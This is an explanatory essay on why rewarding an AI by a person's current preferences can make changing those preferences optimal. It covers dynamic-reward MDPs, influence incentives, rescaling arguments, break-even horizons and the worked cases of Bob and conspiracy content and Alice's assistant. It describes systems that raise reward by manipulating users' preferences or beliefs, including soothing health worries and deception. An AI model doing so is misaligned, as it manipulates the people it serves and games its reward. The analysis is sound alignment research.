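# When Rewarding an AI by a Person's Current Preferences Makes Changing Those Preferences Optimal

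## The reward rule and the question it raises

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. When the system serves a person, the reward usually measures how well an action fits that person's preferences. Most techniques in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, assume that those preferences do not change. Designers obtain one reward function, and the system maximises it from then on.

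People's preferences change, and the systems that serve them are one cause. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions a casual listener whom a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns into an obsessed fan. When a system can change a person's preferences, its designer has to choose whether to judge it by the preferences the person has before the change, after it, or at each moment along the way. One obvious choice, the momentary-preference reward, is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step and add up the scores.

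Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If the system's actions can move someone from preferences that are hard to satisfy to ones that are easy to satisfy, doing so may earn the highest total reward. Stuart Russell made a version of this point in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed it for the systems that choose what people see online. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave it a general mathematical form. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites that form as a way to model preference change and AI influence explicitly, then turns from the single user to whole populations.

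### States, actions and totals

The usual model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, and the AI system picks an action *a*. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state *s′*, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step.

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. It may look at the state and at how many steps remain, and it may randomise. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which reward adds up. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total:

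$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 100 now, 90 one step later and about 35 ten steps later. Carroll and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes discounting and leaves a plain sum of the rewards.

Real recommenders fit this description. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Pinterest, presents one. The state is a numerical summary of the user's interests together with the last few items the user saw and how they responded. An action is the choice of one item from a catalogue of hundreds of millions. The reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of different responses, such as saving the item, hiding it or leaving. The policy maximises the discounted total reward over one session, which ends when the user exits.

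### A reward function that moves with the person

An ordinary MDP has one reward function from start to finish. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a tuple

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

in which S and A are the states and actions as before. The new ingredient is Θ, a set of preference states. A preference state θ is whatever in the person fixes how they evaluate the AI's actions at a given moment, and each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The transition function now covers both the world and the person:

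$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

So an action can change what happens outside the person, what the person wants, or both at once.

The term "preference state" covers beliefs and emotions as well as tastes. Carroll and colleagues, who call it a "cognitive state", define it this broadly because the techniques that learn a reward function from human feedback cannot cleanly separate a new taste from a passing mood, a false belief or hunger. They informally define a person's reward function under θ as whatever a state-of-the-art learning technique would output if someone used it on the person now. By that definition, a person's reward function clearly changes, at least over decades.

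Each θ has its own complete reward function, so the same action can have several values. For example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Ordering the burger has a low reward under her earlier preference state and a high reward under her current one. A DR-MDP includes both rewards but doesn't specify which one the assistant should maximise, so someone has to add an objective.

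The momentary-preference reward is one such objective, and Carroll and colleagues name it "real-time reward". For a trajectory ξ, meaning a full record of states, preference states and actions, it is

$$U(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

With γ = 1, this is the undiscounted sum. The subscript *t* on θ means that the reward at each step depends on Alice's preferences at that step. If the subscript were 0 or H instead, the reward at every step would depend on her original or final preferences, respectively.

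Step t uses $\theta_t$, not $\theta_{t+1}$, so an action that changes a person's preferences is scored using the preferences they had before the change. If they object to the change, their objection counts toward the total, but only for as long as they still object.

### Why the rule appeals, and who uses it

The case for the rule is that only the present self experiences the present moment, and so only the present self should judge it. Carroll and colleagues state this intuition fairly before arguing against the rule, and it does have some force. Alice at the counter is the one who eats the burger or goes without. An assistant that overrules her in the name of an earlier Alice looks paternalistic, and an assistant that serves some predicted later Alice looks presumptuous. Scoring each moment by the person who lives through it seems to avoid both. (It does so by adding up numbers from different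 versions of a person as if they were on one scale, which is a contested assumption.)

Suppose training has optimised the assistant for Alice's satisfaction over a long period. Encouraging her to eat well is a daily struggle and earns middling scores. Soothing her worries about her health takes a while, but afterwards she enjoys her fast food and gives high scores, so the assistant does best by soothing her. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied and has scored the assistant honestly throughout, but the Alice who made the original request might well be horrified.

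Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come close to using the momentary-preference reward, although nobody chose it on philosophical grounds. They maximise total engagement over time, such as clicks. A click at step t comes from the user as they are at step t, so the system's reward is $R_{\theta_t}$ regardless of what its designers intended, and the sum of these rewards is the objective above. A chatbot would be in the same position if users rated every reply and training maximised the total rating over whole conversations, though in 2024 Carroll and colleagues did not know this to be common practice.

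Designers may even see an advantage in a reward standard that changes with the user. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that a fixed proxy goal becomes outdated as users' interests evolve. It recommends computing rewards from observed engagement, because these stay in line with users' behaviour over time. This is sensible when interests drift on their own, but it gives no protection when the recommender causes the drift, because the reward adapts to the user's new interests in either case.

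Carroll and colleagues (2022) point out that a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still score well on standard engagement metrics, so long as the user stayed engaged. They also explain why some preferences produce more engagement than others. There may be more content for one taste than for another, or a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a lukewarm interest in many kinds.

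How close the fit is depends on several idealisations. The system's record of a user must be rich enough to reveal their preference state, different users' preferences must change in the same ways, and training must cover the situations that come up in use. Engagement is also an imperfect stand-in for preference. Most recommenders also do not plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that most deployed systems optimised engagement only for the next step, and Ben Ayed and colleagues said much the same in 2025 about web-scale recommenders.

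*RecoMind* is a partial match. It plans ahead only to the end of a session, and its policy learns in a simulator that uses an existing prediction model to simulate the user. The summary of the user's interests carries over from step to step, while the list of recent items and responses changes. A shift in preferences can therefore raise the total reward only if it shows up in that short list and the prediction model detects it. Still, there is a clear commercial incentive to plan further ahead. In live tests on a video platform, the new policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, and session depth by 4.71% among sessions with at least ten interactions.

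### What counts as influence

To say that a system changed someone, one needs to know how they would have turned out otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume that one of the available actions is to do nothing, and they take as their baseline the policy that always does nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Under this inaction baseline the person's preferences still evolve, because people grow up, get bored and meet other people. Write $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of preference states. The baseline gives each possible sequence a probability, and a policy π influences the person if it gives a different set of probabilities:

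$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This differs from asking whether preferences changed. If a teenager's taste in music matures just as it would have without the recommender, the recommender has not influenced it. But if the recommender keeps that taste from maturing, it has influenced the teenager, even though the taste stayed the same. Influence in this sense is not necessarily good or bad, and good tutors and therapists also have it.

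An influence incentive exists when every optimal policy influences the person, which is a demanding condition. Suppose that leaving someone alone and changing their preferences each earn a total reward of 50, and no policy earns more. Both policies are then optimal, so there is no influence incentive, although training might produce either one. When the incentive does exist, a system cannot earn the maximum reward while letting the person's preferences develop naturally.

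The definition also counts side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only the randomness of the system's own actions. The optimal policy acts at random without taking the person into account, but if those actions happen to alter how the person's preferences evolve, there is still an influence incentive. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier defined a narrower notion, the "instrumental control incentive", which depends on whether an agent could get a different amount of reward if it could set a variable directly. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because accidental influence is not always harmless. An influence incentive therefore depends on the objective and the environment, and implies nothing about what the system intends.

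The weak spot is the baseline, because one can stipulate what doing nothing means in a toy model, but a social media feed has to show something. Researchers who study how algorithms amplify content face the same problem. They perhaps most often compare against a feed in reverse chronological order, while others have used a rival recommender, no platform at all, or random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations in 2022 to approximate having no recommender. The answer to who influenced whom depends somewhat on which baseline is chosen.

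### Preferences as one more part of the state

A DR-MDP looks like a new kind of problem. With the momentary-preference reward as its objective, it is an ordinary MDP.

To see this, treat the pair (s, θ) as a single, larger state. The transition function already gives the probability of the next pair from the current pair and the action, so it needs no change. For the reward, define

$$\dot R\big((s,\theta),a,(s',\theta')\big)=R_\theta(s,a,s')$$

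This is one fixed function, even though the person's preferences vary, because θ is now part of its input. Any given policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities in the MDP and the DR-MDP, and each trajectory earns the same reward at every step in both. Every policy therefore has the same expected total in both models, so the same policies are optimal. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that any way of scoring whole trajectories reduces to an MDP, but their construction has to store the entire history in the state. Here, adding the current θ to the state is enough.

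The reduction shows where the pull towards influence comes from. Let $V_h(s,\theta)$ be the most that any policy can expect to earn with h steps left, and set $V_0=0$. The standard recursion for MDPs then reads

$$V_h(s,\theta)=\max_a\sum_{s',\theta'}T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)\Big[R_\theta(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{h-1}(s',\theta')\Big]$$

$R_\theta$ evaluates the present step using the person's present preferences. Their next preferences, θ′, affect only $V_{h-1}$, the reward still to come. If one θ′ has a higher $V_{h-1}$ than another, an action that leads to it gains the difference, just as a delivery robot gains by ending a trip close to its next parcel. The recursion does not mark θ as belonging to a person and s as belonging to the world. The way preferences respond to actions is another regularity of the environment, and a policy gets more reward by exploiting it.

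Real systems cannot observe θ and have to infer it from what people do. This makes the optimal policy harder to find but does not remove the incentive, since a system can earn reward from a change that it never represents explicitly. Kanwal and Tran build a similar model, with beliefs as a separate component of the state beside preferences, so that designers can limit how the person's part of the state changes. The reduction identifies the problem that a system solves if someone chooses to maximise this sum, and leaves open whether anyone should.

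### Bob and the conspiracy content

The running example comes from Carroll and colleagues. Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing at every step. He has two preference states. In his natural state, he dislikes conspiracy theories. Conspiracy content puts him in the influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. The model has only one external state, so it fits in a small table.

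| Bob's preferences when the system acts | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | Scores 10; Bob stays natural | Scores −100; Bob becomes influenced |
| Influenced | Scores −100; Bob returns to natural | Scores 100; Bob stays influenced |

Each row is one reward function. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later comes to believe it. Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he later stops believing it. No policy is optimal under both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

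Bob's influenced preferences also need upkeep. As soon as the system does nothing, he scores that step at −100 and goes back to his natural state, so a single exposure does not settle the matter for good. Under the inaction baseline, by contrast, he stays natural throughout. Any policy that shows him conspiracy content before the final step therefore influences him. (The final action can only affect preferences that never get to score anything.)

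In another example by Carroll and colleagues, Diana lies tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then scores further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. This case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people who want the system to leave Bob alone will feel less sure about Diana. Optimality cannot distinguish the two cases, because the same policy is optimal in both.

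Leaving Bob alone earns 10, 10, 10 and so on. Showing him conspiracy content at every step earns −100, then 100, 100 and so on. Without discounting, leaving him alone earns more in total over one or two steps, but showing him the content earns more over three or more. For people in general, the question is how the better choice depends on the reward in each preference state, how much reward is lost in changing their preferences, whether the change lasts, how far ahead the system plans and how heavily it discounts the future.

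## Assigning rewards to each preference state

To find out whether influencing a person's preferences is optimal in a given model, a modeller needs to assign a reward to every action in every preference state. This requires deciding which changes in the person count as a change of preference state, and what scale to use for each state's rewards. The choice of scale matters more because it alone can determine whether influence is optimal.

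### What belongs in a preference state

Suppose an assistant serves someone breakfast, and ten minutes later she scores a second breakfast far lower than she scored the first. If fullness is part of θ, the assistant has changed her preferences, though few people would describe it that way. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example and call this description debatable. They also find it strange to say that a person's reward function has changed when only their beliefs about the world have. On this view, hunger, mood and beliefs belong in the external state *s*. Economists have argued over the same distinction for decades. George Stigler and Gary Becker maintained in 1977 that assuming differences in tastes had never explained any significant behaviour.

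The case for a broad θ is mostly practical, because a technique that learns rewards from feedback detects temporary states as well as tastes. It infers a preference for doughnuts when someone eats one after resolving not to, and a wish to lose when a weak chess player blunders. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and arousal alter how people weigh risk and delay, so even a state that lasts an hour can change what a person would choose. If the technique cannot remove these effects, a model that omits them from θ will assign one reward to an action that the person scores differently from hour to hour.

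Noise makes it harder to decide which changed answers should count as new preference states. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, each of which included the same six pairs twice. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some of these changes may be changes of mind, and others may come from fatigue or inattention. Giving every changed answer its own preference state would therefore add noise to Θ, but ignoring them all would exclude real changes of mind.

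Under the momentary-preference reward, the optimal policies are the same whether a feature such as hunger, *h*, is included in the preference state, as $R_{(\theta,h)}(s,a,s')$, or in the external state, as $R_{\theta}((s,h),a,(s',h'))$, because the reward at each step is the same. The choice does affect which policies count as influence, since influence is defined only in terms of the sequence of preference states. For example, serving breakfast counts as influence if hunger is part of θ. A system that earns more reward by deceiving someone may have no influence incentive under this definition if beliefs are part of *s*, even though deception is still optimal.

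Carroll and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest that anyone who models beliefs separately should also choose an objective that a system cannot increase by making those beliefs worse. One such objective scores each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Without such a safeguard, the broad θ looks like the safer choice. It raises false alarms about breakfast, but it still counts deception as a change in θ.

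### Where a higher number can come from

Suppose Θ is settled and a person scores 10 per step in one preference state and 100 in another. The gap could have quite different causes.

One reason changing a person's preferences can be optimal is that the new preferences fit better with what the system can supply. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which a human player and a robot put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. Each soup is worth 25 points and takes three onions but only one plate. The human also gets θ extra points for each onion and 1 − θ for each plate, where θ is between 0 and 1 and reflects which job they prefer. A player who cares only about plates can collect 1 extra point per soup, while one who cares only about onions can collect 3.

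Doing a job makes the player like it more. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, so a player who starts at 0 goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The kitchen also has more work for a player who likes onions, so the robot can gain by blocking the plates until the player, who still wants soups, starts on the onions instead.

Alternatively, the new self may expect less. Alice's assistant raised her scores mainly by soothing her worries, after which she stopped judging her meals by their effect on her health. A clearer case is adapted from another example by Carroll and colleagues. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, so he scores his day at −1. In the original, the assistant can only raise his target. An assistant that could lower it to one unit would raise his score to 0 while he drank the same amount. Philosophers and economists call a related phenomenon adaptive preference,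 the subject of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983).

The new self may also just report larger numbers. Suppose a user learns that support staff get into trouble for anything below five stars, and starts giving five stars to service she used to give three. She enjoys the service no more than before and would make the same choices. A system that maximises the sum of her ratings still gets more reward by teaching her to rate this way.

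A reward function contains the reward's value but not its cause. Observing people's choices only partly helps identify that cause. The *Overcooked* player's choices show that their preference has reversed, because they now pick onions over plates. But a lowered standard or an inflated scale can leave every ranking unchanged, so choices may not reveal it.

The usual statistical model of choice makes the problem precise. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common one in machine learning and alignment. The probability that a person picks option *c* is

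$$P(c)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

where U is the person's utility and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Now add 20 to the utility of every option. Each term grows by the same factor, $e^{20\beta}$, which cancels, and every probability stays where it was. Doubling every utility and halving β changes nothing either. Choices within one preference state therefore fix neither the zero point nor the unit of that state's rewards. If the modeller sets β to 1 by convention, the unit depends on how consistent the person is, and someone who merely becomes less erratic will appear to care more. The momentary-preference reward needs both the zero point and the unit, because it adds a number from one state to a number from another.

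### Two selves who would both rather be left alone

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the result depends entirely on the choice of zero point. A person has two preference states, original and influenced. The influence action always leads to the influenced state, and doing nothing always leads back to the original one.

| Preference state when the system acts | System does nothing | System influences |
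| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In both states, the person scores inaction 5 points higher than influence. The policy of never influencing the person is optimal under both reward functions, so this example has none of the normative ambiguity of Bob's.

The momentary-preference reward nevertheless favours influence at every step except the last. To see why, compare the two rows. Each action earns exactly 20 more in the influenced state and leads to the same place from either state. So with any number *h* of steps left, and no discounting,

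$$V_h(\text{influenced})=V_h(\text{original})+20$$

With at least two steps left, influencing the person reduces the current reward by 5 and raises the total reward from later steps by 20. The net gain is 15, whichever state the person is in. On the last step, there are no later rewards to raise, so the system does nothing.

Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 10 × 5 = 50. Influencing nine times and then stopping earns 0 on the first step, 20 on each of the next eight and 25 on the last, or 185 in total. Now let each self judge the whole course of events by its own reward function:

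| Who scores all ten steps | Inaction throughout | Influence nine times, then inaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original self | 50 | 5 |
| Influenced self | 250 | 205 |
| Each self scores the steps it lives through | 50 | 185 |

Both selves rate the second policy 45 points worse. It scores higher under the momentary-preference reward only because most of its steps are evaluated on the influenced self's scale, where everything scores 20 points higher.

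The problem can also arise without momentary scoring. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while they act on it. In its running example, a child will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends. The goal of becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and the goal of becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises reward asks the mother. Agents that can steer their own learning in this way may choose actions that are sure to lose reward under every reward function they are learning about. In that setting, only the reward function the agent ends up with counts, and rewards are not summed across selves. In both cases, the agent compares the sizes of rewards from different reward functions, so it can choose an option that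 scores lower than an alternative under all of them.

### What a change of scale does

The zero point and the unit can both vary by state. Replace each reward function with

$$\tilde R_\theta=a_\theta R_\theta+b_\theta,\qquad a_\theta>0$$

If a person in state θ judges whole trajectories by their own reward function, this change multiplies every policy's expected total by $a_\theta$ and adds $b_\theta H$, or $b_\theta$ times the sum of the discount weights if rewards are discounted. For a fixed horizon $H$, the added amount is the same for every policy, so the person ranks all policies exactly as before.

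The momentary-preference reward becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(a_{\theta_t}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+b_{\theta_t}\big)$$

and here the multipliers and the added amounts depend on which preference states the trajectory passes through. A policy can earn more just by steering the person into states with a generous scale. The ranking of policies is sure to survive only if every state gets the same *a* and the same *b*.

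In the example of the two selves, the influenced row is the original row plus 20. If we replace 20 with *c*, the argument above gives influence a net value of *c* − 5 on every step but the last. When *c* is 20, there is an influence incentive. At 5 the policies tie, so the incentive is gone, and at 0 the two reward functions are identical and inaction is strictly better. Raising *c* can therefore create the incentive, and lowering it can remove it, without changing what either self wants.

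Bob's incentive also depends on scale. His natural self's rewards run from −100 to 10, and his influenced self's from −100 to 100. Stretch or squeeze each so that it runs from 0 to 1, which means replacing a reward *r* with (*r* + 100)/110 in the natural state and (*r* + 100)/200 in the influenced one:

| Bob's preferences when the system acts | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
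| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 1 | 0 |
| Influenced | 0 | 1 |

On the old scale, leaving Bob alone for ten steps earned 100, and showing him conspiracy content throughout earned −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. On the new scale, the totals are 10 and 9. Over H steps they are H and H − 1, so constant influence always earns one point less. No mixed policy does better than leaving him alone. A policy that shows the content to natural Bob scores 0 on that step and cannot make up the loss, because no step is worth more than 1.

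That last observation applies to many cases besides Bob's. Let M be the highest reward that any reachable preference state assigns to any step. If some policy earns M at every step without influencing the person, there is no influence incentive.

*Proof.* The policy earns $M\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t$. No policy can earn more, since no step is worth more than M. The policy is therefore optimal, and it does not influence the person. An influence incentive requires every optimal policy to influence the person, so there is none. ∎

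When all the reward functions run from 0 to 1, M is 1 in every state. For a person whose preferences would not change under the inaction baseline, the condition then requires that the system can give the starting self the best score on its own scale at every step without changing its preferences. On Bob's original scale the condition fails, because natural Bob never scores anything above 10 and M is 100.

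The words "without influencing the person" are needed because a system sometimes cannot give a person's starting self what he wants and also leave his preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. The result also allows ties with policies that do influence the person, but there are none in the rescaled Bob example, since changing his preferences loses a full point.

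If the best policy that does not influence the person falls short of M by ε at each step, then influence can add at most εH to the undiscounted total reward.

Designers could put every reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, which would protect Bob. The drawback is that this would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana off her couch, because her numbers match his.

The other problem is that someone has to choose which outcomes mark the ends of the scale. Suppose the original Alice would give a 1 only to good health without effort, which no assistant can provide. Daily encouragement earns 0.5, the day on which the assistant soothes her worries earns 0, and every day after that earns 1. Over ten days, encouragement earns a total of 5 and soothing earns 9. If her scale instead covers only outcomes the assistant can bring about, encouragement becomes the best option and earns 1 a day, for a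 total of 10, while soothing still earns 9. The incentive to change her preferences disappears, even though Alice and her assistant are the same in both cases.

### Whether the scores of successive selves add up to anything

A defender of the momentary-preference reward can accept this arithmetic but reply that nobody is free to choose the scale. If influenced Bob really gets 100 from a step and natural Bob only 10, then rescaling both to the same range misrepresents how much each gets. The defender concludes that, given the true values, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is right, and that the discomfort this causes is no argument against it.

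The example of the two selves can also support this defence. Perhaps a person who would score life at 25 is better off than one who scores it at 5, and the two selves are wrong to agree to refuse the change. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system should shift the person towards higher reward after all.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the defence rests on two assumptions. The one less open to objection is additivity, the idea that how well things go for someone over time is the sum of how well they go at each moment. James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" view of well-being in 1986, and Parfit also disputed it. Carroll and colleagues accept it for the sake of argument, since every objective they compare is built from sums. They add that it need not restrict much, because if the state records the full history, one can set the reward to zero until the end and then give a single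 score for the whole course of events.

The harder assumption is comparability, which means that a point from one self is worth as much as a point from another. Carroll and colleagues try to stay neutral on it. Even someone who accepts it needs a way to measure rewards accurately between states as well as within them. Bob's numbers were not measured this way. They were chosen as values he might plausibly report if asked, in each state, to put a number on every outcome. Two sets of answers collected like this have no common unit, and each self would have a reason to exaggerate.

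The paper argues that the person's own judgment should be final in the case of the two selves who agree. If being the other self were worth so much, each reward function should already reflect that, and neither does. This seems a strong reply where the selves agree, but it can't settle Bob's case, because his selves disagree. The paper makes a similar objection to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people facing such decisions should take a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. It questions whether the weights can be cleanly separated from the utilities, and raises the concern that someone who reconsiders the weights at each decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

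None of this removes the incentive. The dispute is over whether the total measures anything worth maximising, but a system can be trained to maximise it either way. A recommender that maximises clicks, for example, counts every click equally, whichever self makes it. This puts all the clicks on one scale, so there is a definite answer to whether every optimal policy influences the user. The philosophical objection matters for deciding whether to build the system, but it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

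Recent work mostly tries to avoid needing a common scale. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preferences, their later ones, both, an average or none of these, and answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or reflected newly adopted values. (Averaging utilities requires a common scale just as much as summing them does.) *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues against requiring every pair of options to be ranked. When utilities compete, it keeps a separate payoff for each instead of adding them. It also objects to the usual way of collecting preference data, which forces people to choose between two options even when they find them incomparable. Tan and colleagues had already made a related objection, that utility numbers neglect values that may have no common measure.

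The proposal concerns competing utilities in general, but it also applies to successive selves. Each self has its own entry and scores all ten steps. For the two selves who agree, inaction yields (50, 250) and near-constant influence yields (5, 205). Inaction is better for both selves, so no exchange rate between their scores is needed. For Bob, with his natural self first, constant inaction yields (100, −1000) and constant exposure yields (−1000, 1000). Neither option is better for both selves, so the method doesn't rank them.

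Carroll and colleagues' proposal, ParetoUD, resolves such deadlocks by choosing inaction. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. It then rules out any accepted policy if another accepted policy scores higher for at least one self and no lower for the others. ParetoUD compares scores only within each self's reward function, so rescaling a function has no effect. In both examples only inaction qualifies, and Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations too.

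Kanwal and Tran (2026) instead ask whether the person would endorse the whole course of events from their final preference state. Only the final self judges, so there is nothing to add up across selves. On its own, this test would allow a system to turn Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist, and they combine it with limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences and beliefs. They also discuss how to measure conflict between the urges, goals and values a person has at a single moment. They suggest comparing normalised utilities when the size of the numbers is meaningful, and counting how many pairs of options the two rankings put in opposite order when only the order can be trusted. Applied to successive selves, the second measure would show no conflict between the person who scores 5 and 0 and the person who scores 25 and 20.

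## Weighing the gain against the cost of changing someone

Once a modeller has put every preference state on one scale, they can calculate whether changing a person is optimal. In the simplest case, the person gives a reward of $r_0$ per step if the system leaves them alone. Changing them takes $k$ steps, during which they give $c$ per step, and afterwards they give $r_1$ per step. Suppose that $c < r_0 < r_1$, that the change always succeeds and is permanent, and that all three rewards are constant over time.

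### The break-even horizon

Over H steps, leaving the person alone earns $Hr_0$. Changing them from the first step earns *c* for *k* steps and $r_1$ for the remaining H − *k*. Without discounting, influence earns more when

$$kc+(H-k)r_1>Hr_0$$

Collecting the terms in H gives $H(r_1-r_0)>k(r_1-c)$. Since $r_1-r_0$ is positive, we can divide by it:

$$H>\frac{k(r_1-c)}{r_1-r_0}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even horizon. If H equals it, the two policies tie, so there is no influence incentive. If $r_1$ were no higher than $r_0$, no horizon would be long enough to create one.

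The same quantity is easier to read in this form:

$$k+\frac{k(r_0-c)}{r_1-r_0}$$

Each step spent changing the person yields *c* instead of $r_0$, so the whole change gives up $k(r_0-c)$, which Carroll and colleagues call the opportunity cost of influence. Each later step yields $r_1-r_0$ more than leaving the person alone would. The fraction is therefore the number of later steps needed to make up this loss. The *k* in front is there because the gains start only after the change is complete.

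No other timing does better than these two policies. Waiting before starting replaces steps worth $r_1$ with steps worth $r_0$, so if the change increases total reward at all, starting at once increases it most. Stopping halfway doesn't help either, because the steps already spent can't be recovered and fewer steps are now needed to finish the change.

For Bob, $r_0$ is 10, *c* is −100, $r_1$ is 100 and *k* is 1. Maintaining his influenced preferences requires continuing to show him conspiracy content, which he then scores at 100. The first exposure loses 110 relative to leaving him alone, because he scores it at −100 instead of 10. Each later step gains 90. The break-even horizon is 200/90, or about 2.22 steps, so influence yields a higher total over three steps or more. Over two steps, the total is 20 if he is left alone and 0 if he is shown the content. Over three, the totals are 30 and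 100.

Carroll and colleagues also give this threshold in their main text, but two of their appendix tables contradict it. One lists influencing Bob as optimal at every horizon, and the other lists it as optimal at any horizon above 1. The two-step totals show that both are wrong. The second table correctly lists "above 2" for Diana, whose numbers are identical to Bob's.

H can also mean the number of steps a system looks ahead each time it chooses an action, even if the interaction lasts much longer. The threshold for starting to influence Bob stays the same. A system that looks two steps ahead never starts, however long it serves him. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies, that system keeps showing him conspiracy content, because he scores seeing it at 100 and not seeing it at −100.

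If changing Bob takes five steps of content he dislikes, the opportunity cost rises to 550, which takes 6.11 later steps to make up. With the five steps of the change, that comes to 11.11, so H must be at least 12. Leaving him alone earns 110 over 11 steps and changing him earns 100, but over 12 steps the totals are 120 and 200. A recommender that plans only to the end of a session, as Pinterest's does, would therefore not gain from such a slow change in a ten-item session.

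Only the ratios between the payoff differences matter. Carroll and colleagues include a two-step change with payoffs of 1, −10 and 10, which are Bob's divided by ten. With either set of payoffs, the system can't complete the change over a single step. Over two to four steps it can, but it loses by doing so, and from five steps onwards it gains.

If natural Bob objects more strongly, the break-even horizon gets longer, but there is still one. With a one-step change, influence fails to increase total reward over H steps only if he scores the first exposure at 100 − 90H or lower, which is −800 for ten steps and −8,900 for a hundred. Carroll and colleagues consider the argument that if the change were truly bad for him, his objection should grow with the horizon in this way. They reply that natural Bob would then be setting his score to outweigh those of his influenced self, who could raise his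 own scores in return, and so on without end.

That reply works against strategic scoring, but less well against the objection that a sincere score should already reflect how long the change will last. Someone could honestly object more to losing their judgment for a decade than for an afternoon. If the first step's score includes that concern, *c* depends on H, and the formula for a constant *c* no longer applies.

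### The break-even discount factor

Now let the interaction go on without end, with a discount factor γ below 1. A constant reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). The first *k* steps contribute $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ of this, and all later steps together contribute $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Influence earns more when

$$\frac{c(1-\gamma^k)+r_1\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_0}{1-\gamma}$$

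Multiplying by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma^k>\frac{r_0-c}{r_1-c}$$

The left-hand side is the share of the total weight that falls after the change. The right-hand side is the fraction of the way from *c* to $r_1$ at which $r_0$ lies. Influencing the person earns a weighted average of *c* and $r_1$, which exceeds $r_0$ only if the share of the weight on $r_1$ is greater than that fraction. Without discounting, all H steps count equally, so the share after the change is 1 − *k*/H, and requiring it to exceed the same fraction gives the break-even horizon.

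For Bob, the fraction is 110/200, so γ must exceed 0.55. At γ = 0.5, leaving him alone earns 20 in total and influencing him earns 0. At γ = 0.6, leaving him alone earns 25 and influencing him earns 50. If the change takes five steps, $\gamma^5$ must exceed 0.55, so γ must be above about 0.887. If each of Bob's selves instead scores everything from 0 to 1, then $r_0$ and $r_1$ are both 1 and *c* is 0. The fraction is then 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed.

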